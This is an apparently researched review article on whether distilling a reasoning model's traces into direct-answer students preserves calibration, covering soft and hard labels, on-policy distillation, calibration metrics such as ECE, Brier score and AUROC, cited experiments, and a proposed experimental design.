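# Calibration and expressed confidence of language models after reasoning is distilled away

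## Distilling reasoning into direct answers, and what counts as a model's confidence

A language model can write out its working in a *reasoning trace* before answering a question, or it can give a *direct answer* with nothing before it. Traces raise accuracy on hard problems, but they are slow and expensive to produce, and they make up most of a reasoning model's output. Developers can avoid the delay and expense by training a model to give directly the answers that it, or a stronger model, reached by writing a trace. This is a form of *distillation*, in which a *student* model learns to imitate the outputs of a *teacher* model. Many experiments have measured how this affects the student's accuracy, but few have measured how it affects the student's confidence, meaning whatever signal the student gives of how likely its answer is to be right.

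*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) prints the trace that the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote when asked which country has the Order of the Elephant as its highest honour. The trace starts with Denmark, moves to Britain and Canada, returns to Denmark ("I'm pretty sure it's a Danish order, but I'm not 100% certain"), considers Sweden and Norway, and settles on Denmark, which is correct. Yoon and colleagues also made the model answer without a trace, by closing the trace before the model had written anything, and its accuracy on a set of trivia questions fell only from 72.7% to 69.7%. Its direct answer to the elephant question would presumably be one word, "Denmark".

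Suppose a developer turns the slow answer into a training example for a fast model, the student. The input is the question and the target is "Denmark". The developer discards the trace, including the doubt expressed in it. A question whose trace contained no doubt yields a target of the same form, so the text of neither example shows which answer was shaky. The dispute is over whether the student can still recover the difference from the pattern of answers over thousands of questions.

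### Hard labels, soft labels and on-policy scoring

Distillation began as a way to compress a large model, or an ensemble of models, into a small one. What the student learns about uncertainty depends on what the teacher hands over. Suppose that the teacher, asked about the elephant many times, would answer Denmark in 70% of cases, Sweden in 20% and Norway in 10%. (These numbers are invented.)

A *hard label* is a single answer. If the label is Denmark, the student's loss is −log p(Denmark), where p is the probability the student gives, and the loss is zero only when that probability is 100%. The loss is 0.02 at 98% and 0.36 at 70%, which would match the teacher, so training pushes the student's probability above the teacher's.

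A *soft label* is the teacher's whole set of probabilities, q, and the loss becomes −Σ q(y) log p(y), summed over the possible answers. The student at 98%, with 1% each on Sweden and Norway, now has a loss of 1.40, while a student that matches the teacher has a loss of 0.80, the lowest possible. Averaging the loss over many hard labels sampled independently for the same question would give nearly the same result, but using a single label chosen by majority would not.

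A language model's answer is a string of tokens, and the probability it gives each token depends on everything written before it. A teacher that has just finished a trace ending in Denmark will give "Denmark" a probability close to one, even if it would have reached a different answer on another attempt. A soft label taken at that point is therefore nearly a hard label. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) shows the general tendency in reasoning models, where a score based on token log-probabilities was 3% to 20% higher in the answers than in the traces before them.

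In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) distinguishes on-policy from off-policy methods by which model produces the text on which the student and teacher are compared. In the simplest version of on-policy distillation, which *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the most common, the loss for each token is the log of the student's probability for it minus the log of the teacher's. If the student writes "Sweden" with probability 0.5 and the teacher would give it 0.2, the loss for that token is positive because the student's probability is higher.

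Averaged over what the student writes, this loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]. The forward version, which soft labels use, swaps p and q. Both are zero only when the student matches the teacher, but they penalise mismatches differently. The student at 98% has a forward divergence of 0.59 from the elephant teacher and a reverse divergence of 0.28. The reverse measure penalises a student lightly for ignoring the teacher's minority answers, and *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes it as drawing students towards the teacher's dominant answers. A developer can combine either measure with text from either model, so on-policy training does not necessarily have this effect.

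### Copying, shortening and removing the trace

Researchers use "distilling reasoning" for different things. Most commonly, they mean that a student model trains on a teacher's reasoning traces and then writes traces of its own. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) calls this practice widely used, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was trained this way from the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its hesitation over the elephant shows that such a student can still write hedges. The student's trace also plays some part in reaching the answer. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), an audit of distillation on medical exam questions, cut off each of the student's traces after every step and measured the probability of the option the model would finally choose. The results ruled out the simple explanation that the student picks an option first and then adds reasons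 for it.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, shortened a reasoning model's traces by forbidding it to write "alternatively", "another", "but", "hmm", "verify" and "wait". The ban would have blocked the sentence "Wait, maybe it's from another country" in the elephant trace, which contains two of these words. Shortening a trace can therefore also remove expressions of doubt, even though the student still writes out reasoning before it answers.

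Jiang and colleagues also made the teacher skip its trace, and trained small students on each kind of output. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, one 3-billion-parameter student scored 20.1% after training on full traces, 21.9% on pruned ones and 23.4% on solutions written without a trace. However, the solutions written without a trace were slightly longer than an ordinary model's step-by-step solutions, so they were not direct answers. Most of the steps had probably moved from the trace into the solution.

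Removal trains the student to go from the question to the answer without any written reasoning. The student then has no trace in which to express doubt, so the problem of lost doubt arises in full. Copying and shortening provide evidence about this case only by analogy. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) is one borderline case. It replaces the written trace with a short sequence of abstract tokens, so the model still computes step by step before it answers, but not in readable words.

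### Yu and colleagues' experiment of 2024

*Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), from Meta, was an early and clear attempt to remove written reasoning through distillation. The terms come from psychology, where they refer to quick and deliberate thinking. In the paper, System 1 means a model that answers directly, and System 2 means any method that has the model write intermediate text first. The teacher and student were the same model, Llama-2-70B-chat, which is now several generations old.

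This form of distillation needs questions but no answer key. The model answers each question several times by the slow method, and the majority answer becomes the target. If no answer has a majority, the researchers drop the question. For tasks such as judging which of two replies is better, the model instead judges the pair in both orders, and the researchers keep the example only if the verdict stays the same. They then discard all the intermediate text and fine-tune the model, now the student, on the question-answer pairs, which give it one hard label per question.

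One task was to join the last letters of two words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". The original model was right 30.0% of the time when it answered directly, and 44.5% of the time with two-step Rephrase and Respond, in which it restates the question in more detail before answering. The distilled student reached 98.0% with outputs about as short as the original model's direct answers.

Not all of that gain came from the reasoning. When Yu and colleagues distilled the model's own direct answers with the same majority filter, accuracy rose to 69.5%, so training on a model's most frequent answers helps by itself, at least on a task this narrow. The filter also mattered, since the student trained on the slow method's answers reached 87.5% without it. Its effect on confidence is a separate issue, because it drops the questions on which the teacher's answers were inconsistent.

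| Task | Direct answer | With intermediate text | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining last letters | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Trivia with a misleading hint in the question | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Judging replies (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
| Grade-school mathematics | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |

In the coin-flip task, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone. The student roughly matched its teacher's accuracy but did not exceed it, and distilling the model's direct answers instead did not improve accuracy (54.5%). The method's appeal is clearest in the judging task, where the student achieved better agreement than the slow judge while writing four tokens per verdict instead of about 2,100.

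Mathematics was where distillation failed. Yu and colleagues sampled ten worked solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and kept 7,461 majority answers, of which 56.8% were correct. The student trained on these answers solved 7.1% of the test problems, no better than the original model answering directly. Taking the majority of ten attempts raised this only to 7.35%. Noisy labels can hardly be the whole explanation, because a student that had learned to reproduce them would have scored far higher. More likely, the model could not do several steps of arithmetic without writing them down.

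The paper reports accuracy, agreement with human judges, consistency when the order of two replies is swapped, and length. Neither the main text nor the appendix measures *calibration*, the match between confidence and accuracy. The mathematics student model was wrong on about 93 problems in 100 and answered each in about 18 tokens. The published figures don't show whether it gave those answers probabilities of around 7%, which would match its accuracy, or 90%, which would make it severely overconfident.

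### Masked self-distillation

More recently, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) pursued the same aim with on-policy training in *Masked Self-Distillation*, using two copies of one model, Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The teacher copy is given the question and the first part of a reasoning trace. The student copy gets only the question and writes a response, and training lowers the reverse KL divergence between the two copies' probabilities at each token. Because the teacher behaves as though that part of the reasoning were already done, the student learns to start from there. If the teacher is given the first 30% of the trace, the student's own trace gets shorter. If the teacher is given all of it, the student should go straight to the solution. They trained on problems that the teacher had solved correctly. In the related *Masked Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati tried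 a similar transfer from a 4-billion-parameter teacher to a different model an eighth of its size.

On GSM8K, the fully masked 4-billion-parameter student no longer produced a reasoning trace, but it seems to have kept a good deal of the working in its answers. It wrote 302 tokens per problem, although each answer is a single number. Its accuracy was 91.4%, against 94.2% for the reasoning teacher, with about an eighth of the text. Before any training, the same model with its reasoning mode off had scored 86.1% in 258 tokens. *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026) reports a clearer case of reasoning being removed, on questions about long documents. The paper describes a check that the reasoning had not simply moved outside the trace, and responses averaged 132 tokens, against 1,637 with visible reasoning.

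Kalwar and colleagues did get direct answers on their other task, which was to colour the points of a small graph so that no two connected points shared a colour. The fully masked student wrote about 67 tokens, roughly the length of the list of colours. Its accuracy was 11.5%, compared with 29.2% for the untrained model with reasoning off and 91.9% for the teacher. A student trained instead on hard labels, with the teacher's solutions as fixed targets, reached 88.7% in 68 tokens on graphs like those in training. On harder graphs its accuracy fell to 11.4% and 26.2%, depending on how the graphs were built.

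That hard-label student is very close to the case at issue. It had learned from a reasoning teacher to answer immediately, and its answers had the same form and length whether the problems were familiar or not. But it was right nine times in ten on familiar problems and one time in nine on some unfamiliar ones. A usable confidence signal would have been much lower on those unfamiliar problems. Kalwar and colleagues measured accuracy and length but did not look for such a signal.

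### Stated confidence, token probability and the answer distribution

What would such a signal look like? *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the usual ways of reading a model's confidence by whether they rely on the model's words, on its token probabilities or on its consistency over repeated answers. (Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, but that is a way for an outsider to look in.)

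*Stated confidence* is what the model writes about its own confidence, as a number or a phrase. Yoon and colleagues offered their models ten phrases, from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". *Token probability* is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. Multiplying these together would give longer answers lower scores, so researchers often take the geometric mean. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) writes this mean as exp[(1/m) Σ ln p(tᵢ)] for an answer of m tokens, where each probability depends on the question and the tokens already written. The *answer distribution* is how often the model gives each answer when it answers the same question many times. The most common answer's share is the model's *self-consistency*.

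A model can have three different confidences in the same answer. In the elephant example, again with invented numbers, a reasoning model answers 20 times, each time with a fresh trace. It says Denmark 14 times, Sweden four times and Norway twice, so its self-consistency is 70%. In one of the runs that ended in Denmark, the probability of the token "Denmark" just after the trace is 0.99. Asked how sure it is, the model writes "Highly likely", which means 80% to 90% on the scale of Yoon and colleagues.

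The gap between 70% and 99% has a simple source. If x is the question, z a trace and y an answer, then

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over all traces z.

The left side is the answer distribution. The last factor on the right is the answer's probability after one trace. This probability can be close to one for the answer each trace reaches, even when different traces reach different answers. The uncertainty is then in which trace the model samples, so measuring confidence at the end of a single trace misses it. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) makes this precise by tracking, as the trace grows, the distribution over final answers given what the model has written so far.

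A model's stated confidence can also change while its answer stays the same. Yoon and colleagues asked R1-Distill-Qwen-32B which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, and made it stop and answer at every point in its reasoning trace. The model always answered Cleisthenes, but its stated confidence rose when it confirmed a detail, fell when it raised Pericles as an alternative, and rose again when it ruled him out.

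A student that answers directly has no trace to average over, so the probability of the whole answer and the answer distribution are the same thing, provided that one samples from the model's unaltered probabilities and counts different wordings of an answer together. The question about the distilled elephant student is then whether it gives "Denmark" a probability of about 0.70, the figure for its teacher over many traces, or about 0.99, the figure for its teacher after one trace.

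A model's token confidence in an answer can change with the prompt even when the answer stays the same. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) studied five ordinary models that gave an answer and a confidence without reasoning first. None had been distilled to do this. Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The answers had an average token score of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The change of instruction accounted for most of the effect on the comparison with stated confidence. A claim that distillation raised or lowered a model's token confidence therefore means little unless the prompt was the same before and after.

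Stated confidence is an output that a student has to learn separately, and it is often poor in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their token probabilities in a single pass separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the signals on the same questions and found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability. In the worst cases, the model stated high confidence even though its probabilities were spread out. A distilled student could likewise keep its uncertainty in its token probabilities but show none of it in the text a user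 reads, so evidence of overconfidence in one signal does not carry over to the other.

Researchers disagree about what distillation does to these signals. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that "capability transfers by imitation, but confidence cannot safely transfer" from a teacher that had information the student will lack, although the student in their experiments still reasons before it answers. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) supports the more hopeful view that uncertainty can itself be distilled. Its method estimates from the prompt, in a single pass, how widely a model's sampled answers would vary.

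## Measuring calibration with and without reasoning

Choosing between these views requires checking a student's confidence against its record of right and wrong answers. This check should cover both calibration and *discrimination*, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its level. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

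### The measures and their blind spots

Take N answers, where cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The most common measure, *expected calibration error* (ECE), sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. It then compares each bin's average confidence with its share of right answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|, summed over bins b,

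where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Zero is the best score, and the forecaster gets it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the same warning about language models, since a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy has an ECE of zero.

ECE also depends on how the researcher chooses the bins. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that changing the number of bins, or giving them equal numbers of answers instead of equal widths, can change which method scores best. Small samples push ECE upwards. If ten answers each have an even chance of being right, their accuracy will differ from 50% by 12 percentage points on average, so a small test can make a perfectly calibrated model look poorly calibrated.

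Because ECE uses absolute differences, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The *overconfidence gap*, which is mean confidence minus accuracy, shows the direction, but errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, if a model states 90% confidence on half of its answers and 50% on the other half, and is right 70% of the time in each half, its overconfidence gap is zero but its ECE is 0.20.

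The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)². Lower is better, and stating 50% every time earns 0.25. It splits into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + p(1 − p),

where p is overall accuracy. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy among answers given at the same confidence. Resolution is the spread of those groups' accuracies around p, and it rewards separating easy questions from hard ones. The last term has nothing to do with confidence and is largest when accuracy is 50%. Two models with different accuracy can therefore have different Brier scores even if their confidence is equally good.

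AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and call their confidences c₊ and c₋. Then

AUROC = P(c₊ > c₋) + ½ P(c₊ = c₋),

so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the order counts, and halving every confidence leaves the score unchanged. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, chose AUROC for that reason. They were comparing stated confidence, which is often on the wrong scale, with self-consistency, which can take only a few values when there are few samples.

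Zhang and colleagues object to AUROC's half credit for ties. A model that states 100% every time has an AUROC of 0.5, which can look mediocre even though its confidence carries no information. Their *strict pairwise ranking* (SPR) is P(c₊ > c₋) alone, so that model scores zero. One of their distilled students, which still reasoned before it answered, had an SPR of 0.085 on tool-use tasks with an average confidence of 99.6%. But SPR also penalises a model that uses only two levels of confidence, because it will tie often however well it chooses between them.

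### A calibrated teacher and an overconfident student

Suppose that a reasoning teacher answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 54 are right, and 40 at 60%, of which 24 are right. A student that answers directly copies the teacher's confidence on every question, but gets only 42 and 16 right. A second student is exactly as accurate as the first and states 58% every time. (All these numbers are invented.)

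| | Teacher | Student copying the teacher's confidence | Student always stating 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78% | 58% | 58% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Overconfidence gap | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.150 | 0.262 | 0.244 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| SPR | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0 |

The teacher's Brier score is (54 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9² + 24 × 0.4² + 16 × 0.6²) / 100. Its 78 right and 22 wrong answers make 1,716 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 864 pairs, and the two tie in 708. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is (864 + 354) / 1,716. SPR gives no credit for ties, so this perfectly calibrated teacher scores only 0.50.

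The first student faithfully copied the teacher's calibrated confidence numbers but ended up overconfident by 20 points, because answers given with 90% confidence, for example, were correct less often than the teacher's. Agreement with the teacher therefore doesn't show whether a student's confidence is calibrated, though it is easy to measure.

In the table, the copying student's Brier score is 0.112 higher than the teacher's. Miscalibration accounts for 0.040 of that rise, and the remaining 0.072 comes from getting more questions wrong. Resolution is about 0.022 for both, because the two groups of questions still differ in accuracy by 30 points. If the student lowered every confidence by 20 points, its ECE would be zero and its Brier score 0.222, while its AUROC would stay at 0.65. Training a student on its own success rate is an attempt at this kind of correction. The student that always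 states 58% beats the copying student on ECE, overconfidence gap and Brier score, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust.

*Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) states that training a student to match its teacher's outputs transfers accuracy but not necessarily calibration. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) reports a real case that resembles the invented one. Its labels came from a probe on the teacher's activations and were close to calibrated, with 52% average confidence and 50.3% accuracy. The small student trained on them, which scored multiple-choice options directly, had 35.5% average confidence and 29.4% accuracy, so the gap grew from under two points to about six.

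Unlike the invented student's confidence, however, that student's confidence fell a long way along with its accuracy. A student trained on probabilities over the options has to spread its probability when it can't predict which option the teacher gives the most probability. A number written after the answer is easier to copy independently of the answer, so the invented example fits stated confidence best.

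### Where comparisons between modes go wrong

Many models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so it is tempting to compare the two modes and treat the difference as the effect of reasoning on confidence. Accuracy usually differs too, and every measure in the table responds to it. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* found that distillation lowered both ECE and Brier score on medical exam questions, but accuracy by majority vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. A student whose confidence never moved from 95% would also have gained in calibration from such a rise. (The student in that study still reasoned.)

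One remedy is to choose questions on which reasoning hardly changes accuracy, as Yoon and colleagues did with two sets of factual questions. This makes their comparison cleaner, but a student also has the least reasoning to absorb on those questions. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), which compares models' calibration in African languages and in English, instead selects English questions that bring accuracy to the same level. Applied to reasoning, this method would match accuracy by giving the reasoning mode harder questions, so the two modes would be tested on different questions. Keeping the same questions and reporting the parts of the Brier score separately seems better than either approach.

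The name "non-thinking" is also misleading, because a model with thinking turned off can still reason in its response. Yoon and colleagues turned off one model's reasoning by inserting an empty trace, but their prompt still asked every model to reason step by step, first about the answer and then about its confidence. Zhang and colleagues also turned thinking off, but their science prompt ended with a request to reason step by step. Training can blur the modes further. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) trained students on teachers that reasoned, then tested the students with thinking off. They left stray reasoning markers in up to 69.9% of their responses, while the untrained model left none. Making the teacher reason raised the students' thinking-off accuracy by 7.6 to 28.9 points, depending on model size, which the paper attributes to thinking behaviour carrying over into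 non-thinking mode. It would therefore be a mistake to treat those students' confidence as that of models that answer directly. Measuring output length is a simple way to check whether a model is still reasoning.

Some confidence scores are also missing because models do not always write them in a form that a program can read. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, report the share of traces with a usable score alongside their other measures. For the reasoning model Qwen3-14B, that share was 98.0% on one set of factual questions and 72.3% on another, and the ECE covers only the traces with usable scores. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* excludes any condition in which fewer than 80% of the confidences are readable. When *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* counted unreadable responses as wrong and filled in a confidence for them, average ECE rose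 by 0.03 to 0.04 in the African languages and by 0.05 to 0.06 in English. If direct and reasoned answers fail to parse at different rates, that alone could produce a difference in measured calibration.

The way a prompt asks for confidence can change a model's answers. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that some models answered 59% to 76% of questions correctly when asked for a numeric confidence, but only 0.2% to 4.2% when asked to choose from ten named categories. One model still answered 65.2% correctly with the categories, so they can be workable.

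Multiple-choice questions create a different problem, which open questions avoid, because a model can use the options to judge whether its answer is right. Yoon and colleagues noticed that models without long reasoning traces tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options. When it was not, they tended to choose the nearest option and state 85%. Those two levels gave some of these models a better AUROC than their reasoning counterparts, although their Brier scores were worse. A student that answers directly writes no working to compare with the options, so it may lose this cue even if it knows just as much.

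Small models often state nearly the same confidence every time, and most measures then reflect something other than confidence. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited an Apple on-device model that stated 98.8% confidence on average, with an AUROC of 0.47 and an ECE of about 70 points. The paper calls the ECE partly mechanical and relies on the AUROC instead. When confidence is constant, ECE is the difference between that constant and accuracy, so the same stated confidence would have given an ECE of about four points if the model had answered 95% of the questions correctly. AUROC is also hard to interpret when few responses differ in confidence. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, 87% to 97% of responses were at the ceiling, so AUROCs of up to 0.68 depended on the few below it. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence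 Estimates for Classification* (2026) offers a partial fix by computing confidence from the model's probabilities over the digits instead of using the number it wrote. This breaks most of the ties, though it improved AUROC by less than a point.

Confidence measured by self-consistency depends on the number of samples. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses eight responses to each mathematics problem, so the confidence is always a multiple of one eighth. The method groups all responses without a readable answer together, so if five of the eight responses lack one, the prediction becomes "no valid answer" with 62.5% confidence. Small samples also exaggerate the share of the most common answer, which is always 100% when there is only one sample. A researcher who samples a slow teacher four times and a fast student 100 times will therefore tend to overstate the teacher's confidence relative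 to the student's.

### A direct test

A test of whether distillation preserves confidence should start from one base model that can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so that differences in size and knowledge do not affect the comparison. The model in reasoning mode is the teacher. The students start with the same weights and learn to give the teacher's final answers directly.

| Model | Training target | Reason to include it |
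|---|---|---|
| Reasoning teacher | None | Shows the confidence that a student might inherit |
| Base model answering directly | None | Shows how overconfident direct answers were already |
| Unfiltered student | One sampled teacher answer for every question | Shows the effect of distillation without selection |
| Filtered student | Teacher answers that win a majority, with other questions dropped | Shows what the selection adds |
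| Student of direct answers | The base model's own direct answers | Shows the effect of this kind of training when no reasoning lies behind the answers |

The last row is included because Yu and colleagues (2024) found that their model improved on one task even when trained on its own direct answers. The untrained baseline is just as important, because if the base model is already 30 points overconfident when it answers directly, a student that is also 30 points overconfident has not learned its overconfidence from distillation.

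All five would answer the same open questions, none used in training, under the same prompt. The researcher would record stated confidence, token probability and the answer distribution for each, along with output length and the share of unreadable responses. Kim and Kang's results suggest that even a change in prompt wording could outweigh the effect on token probability. Some questions should be harder than those in training, because Kalwar and colleagues' graph-colouring student did well on familiar graphs and badly on unfamiliar ones.

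The results would need to be scored against both the teacher's answer distribution and the truth. On questions like the elephant one, a student that gives one answer 99% of the time has lost the uncertainty of a teacher that gives it 70% of the time. A student that gives its most common answer 70% of the time has kept that uncertainty, but if only half of those answers are right, it is still overconfident because it is less able than its teacher. These problems have different remedies, so a developer needs both scores rather than the student's ECE alone.

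AUROC would also need care, because it can be pooled over all traces or calculated only among traces that answer the same question. Xi and colleagues report both. For their probe on a reasoning model, the same-question AUROC was 0.07 to 0.24 lower than the pooled one, because the probe mostly separated questions the model knew from questions it did not. For a student that answers each question once, the pooled AUROC is the relevant one, since the user has to decide which questions to trust it on.

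### What researchers have tested so far

In August 2026 Lin and colleagues surveyed uncertainty in agents (models that act over many steps with tools) and concluded that whether calibration transfers to smaller student agents "remains largely untested". They found no paper among the 120 in their core set that measured how well confidence predicted an agent's eventual success when the student, rather than the teacher, took the steps. They also defined a *calibration-transfer gap*, the worst miscalibration that can arise when a confidence estimate calibrated on the teacher is applied to the student's behavior.

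The survey gives two reasons why the gap could be large. First, a student's small errors add up over many steps and lead it into situations that its teacher rarely meets. Second, a weaker student fails in situations that its teacher would have handled. The first reason hardly applies to a student that gives a single direct answer, because it has no chain of earlier steps. The second applies in full and explains the failure in the invented example. The survey adds that on-policy distillation might narrow the gap, because the student trains on its own behaviour, but none of the work it reviewed had tested this.

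The closest thing to a direct test since then is in *GLiDE*, published in November, for which Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) built a decision model with 27 billion parameters. The model takes a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each in a single pass, without writing any text. The researchers first trained a reasoning teacher on about 6,400 traces that had reached the right answer. They then had the teacher reason about some 135,000 further questions and recorded its probabilities over the options after each trace. They trained the decision model, as the student, partly on those probabilities but not on the traces.

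The resulting model was well calibrated. On a sample of questions held by the maintainers of a public leaderboard, its ECE was 2.0%, with mean confidence of 82.6% and accuracy of 81.5%. The other nine models in the leaderboard's top ten were overconfident by 2.5 to 10.5 points. The model gave 56% of its answers with at least 90% confidence, and 97.4% of those were right. Calibration was weaker on knowledge questions, where ECE was 7.5%. Allahyar and colleagues applied no correction after training. So a student that answers immediately need not be overconfident, even if it learned partly from a reasoning teacher.

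The student's calibration is much harder to attribute to the reasoning teacher. Allahyar and colleagues do not report the teacher's ECE. The loss on correct answers made up 30% of the student's training loss, and learning from correct answers to more than a million questions could produce good calibration without any teacher. The teacher's reasoning also affected only some of the student's targets. Where the teacher was at least 80% confident without reasoning, the target was its direct probabilities. Elsewhere, the target was the average of its probabilities before and after reasoning, so if the teacher gave an option 50% directly and 99% after a trace, the student's target was about 75%. Averaging is a sensible way to reduce the false certainty at the end of a trace, but it does not give the teacher's answer distribution over many traces. The final stage of training used different teachers.

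One of their experiments compared students trained on correct answers alone with students trained on soft labels as well, using the same 125,000 examples. Soft labels raised accuracy from 88.4% to 89.2%, which was within the variation between training runs. The comparison could also have helped show how soft labels affect calibration, but it does not include ECE.

The smaller models in the same family provide better evidence on whether calibration transfers from teacher to student, though their teacher does not reason either. In the final stage of training, Allahyar and colleagues trained each model to match the output probabilities of an improved 27-billion-parameter model, which had an ECE of 2.1%. The student with about 8 billion parameters had an ECE of 1.7%. The three smaller students were less well calibrated, with an ECE of 6.6% at 2 billion parameters, 7.6% at 0.8 billion and 4.9%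 at 0.4 billion. All three also scored far below their teacher on the leaderboard.

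## The case that distillation produces overconfident students

The well-calibrated student in *GLiDE* learned from correct answers as well as from its teachers. Zhang and colleagues studied students that learn from a better-informed copy of themselves, and they argue that this kind of training leads to overconfidence. The teacher's prompt contains a demonstration, a worked solution or feedback on an earlier attempt, information that justifies greater confidence. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's behaviour, including its confidence, but then has to answer without that information.

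In this set-up, a model writes its reasoning, its answer and then a line such as "Confidence: 0.85". The teacher is the same model with extra context, such as the solution, added to its prompt. Training is on-policy with a reverse KL loss, which treats the digits of the confidence score like any other tokens. A teacher that has seen the solution will put almost all its probability on a score near 1.0, so the student learns to write one too.

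### Three propositions

Let X be the question and Z the teacher's extra context, and let R equal 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The chance of a right answer given the question alone is μ(X) = P(R = 1 | X), and the teacher's chance is μ_T(X, Z) = P(R = 1 | X, Z).

Zhang and colleagues first prove that if the context Z carries any information about R that the question X lacks, no function of the question can reproduce the teacher's chance of success, μ_T(X, Z). For a fixed question, the average of μ_T(X, Z) over contexts is μ(X), so a function g(X) that matched the teacher in every context would have to equal μ(X). The teacher's chance of success would then be the same in every context, which contradicts the assumption that the context adds information. Measured by squared error, the best guess from the question alone is μ(X), and the remaining error is the variance of μ_T across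 contexts. For example, if half of the contexts raised the chance of success to 100% and the rest left it at 40%, the best guess would be 70%, which is off by 30 percentage points in every context.

They then show that the context makes the teacher's output less varied. If A is the reasoning and answer, the chain rule for entropy gives

H(A | X) = H(A | X, Z) + I(A; Z | X),

where the last term is the information that the context carries about the output. As long as that is positive, the teacher's entropy, H(A | X, Z), must be lower than H(A | X). Reverse KL penalises a student for giving probability to outputs that its teacher considers unlikely, so Zhang and colleagues infer that the student will sharpen its own probabilities to match. They call this *entropy collapse*.

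The third proposition is that developers choose contexts that help. If these contexts raise the average chance of success on some questions and lower it on none, the average of μ_T − μ over all questions is positive. A student that adopts the teacher's chance of success as its own confidence will be overconfident by that amount.

The algebra is sound, but it doesn't quite describe a real teacher and student. The first proof assumes that the teacher's success, averaged over contexts, equals the student's. When the contexts are chosen to help, the teacher's success will usually be much higher. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a reasoning model solved 30% of a set of hard problems unaided and 98% with a full solution in its prompt. The best guess at the teacher's success on such problems would be 98%, and an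 unaided model that stated this as its confidence would be overconfident by 68 points. The argument therefore depends mostly on the contexts being chosen to help. This also makes the conclusion conditional, because the μ that matters is the student's success rate after training, and a student that caught up with its teacher could safely copy its confidence.

The entropy proof covers only the teacher, so whether the student's entropy also falls is an empirical question. *DOPD* (2026) gave extra information to the teacher only, to the student only, or to both. When only one of them had it, performance improved slightly at first but later declined, and entropy collapsed. The collapse fits the open-book argument when only the teacher had the extra information, but the argument does not predict it when only the student did, so a mismatch in either direction may be enough to cause it.

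### When the extra information is a reasoning trace

A trace differs from a solution supplied by someone else because the teacher generated it from the question alone. If the teacher always generated the same trace for the same question, Z would be a function of X, and the information terms in the first two propositions would be zero. In practice, traces vary, and so does the answer the teacher gives with high confidence. The student has no access to the trace the teacher generated, so the propositions can still apply. However, the teacher's average success over all its traces depends only on the question, so a student could in principle learn it.

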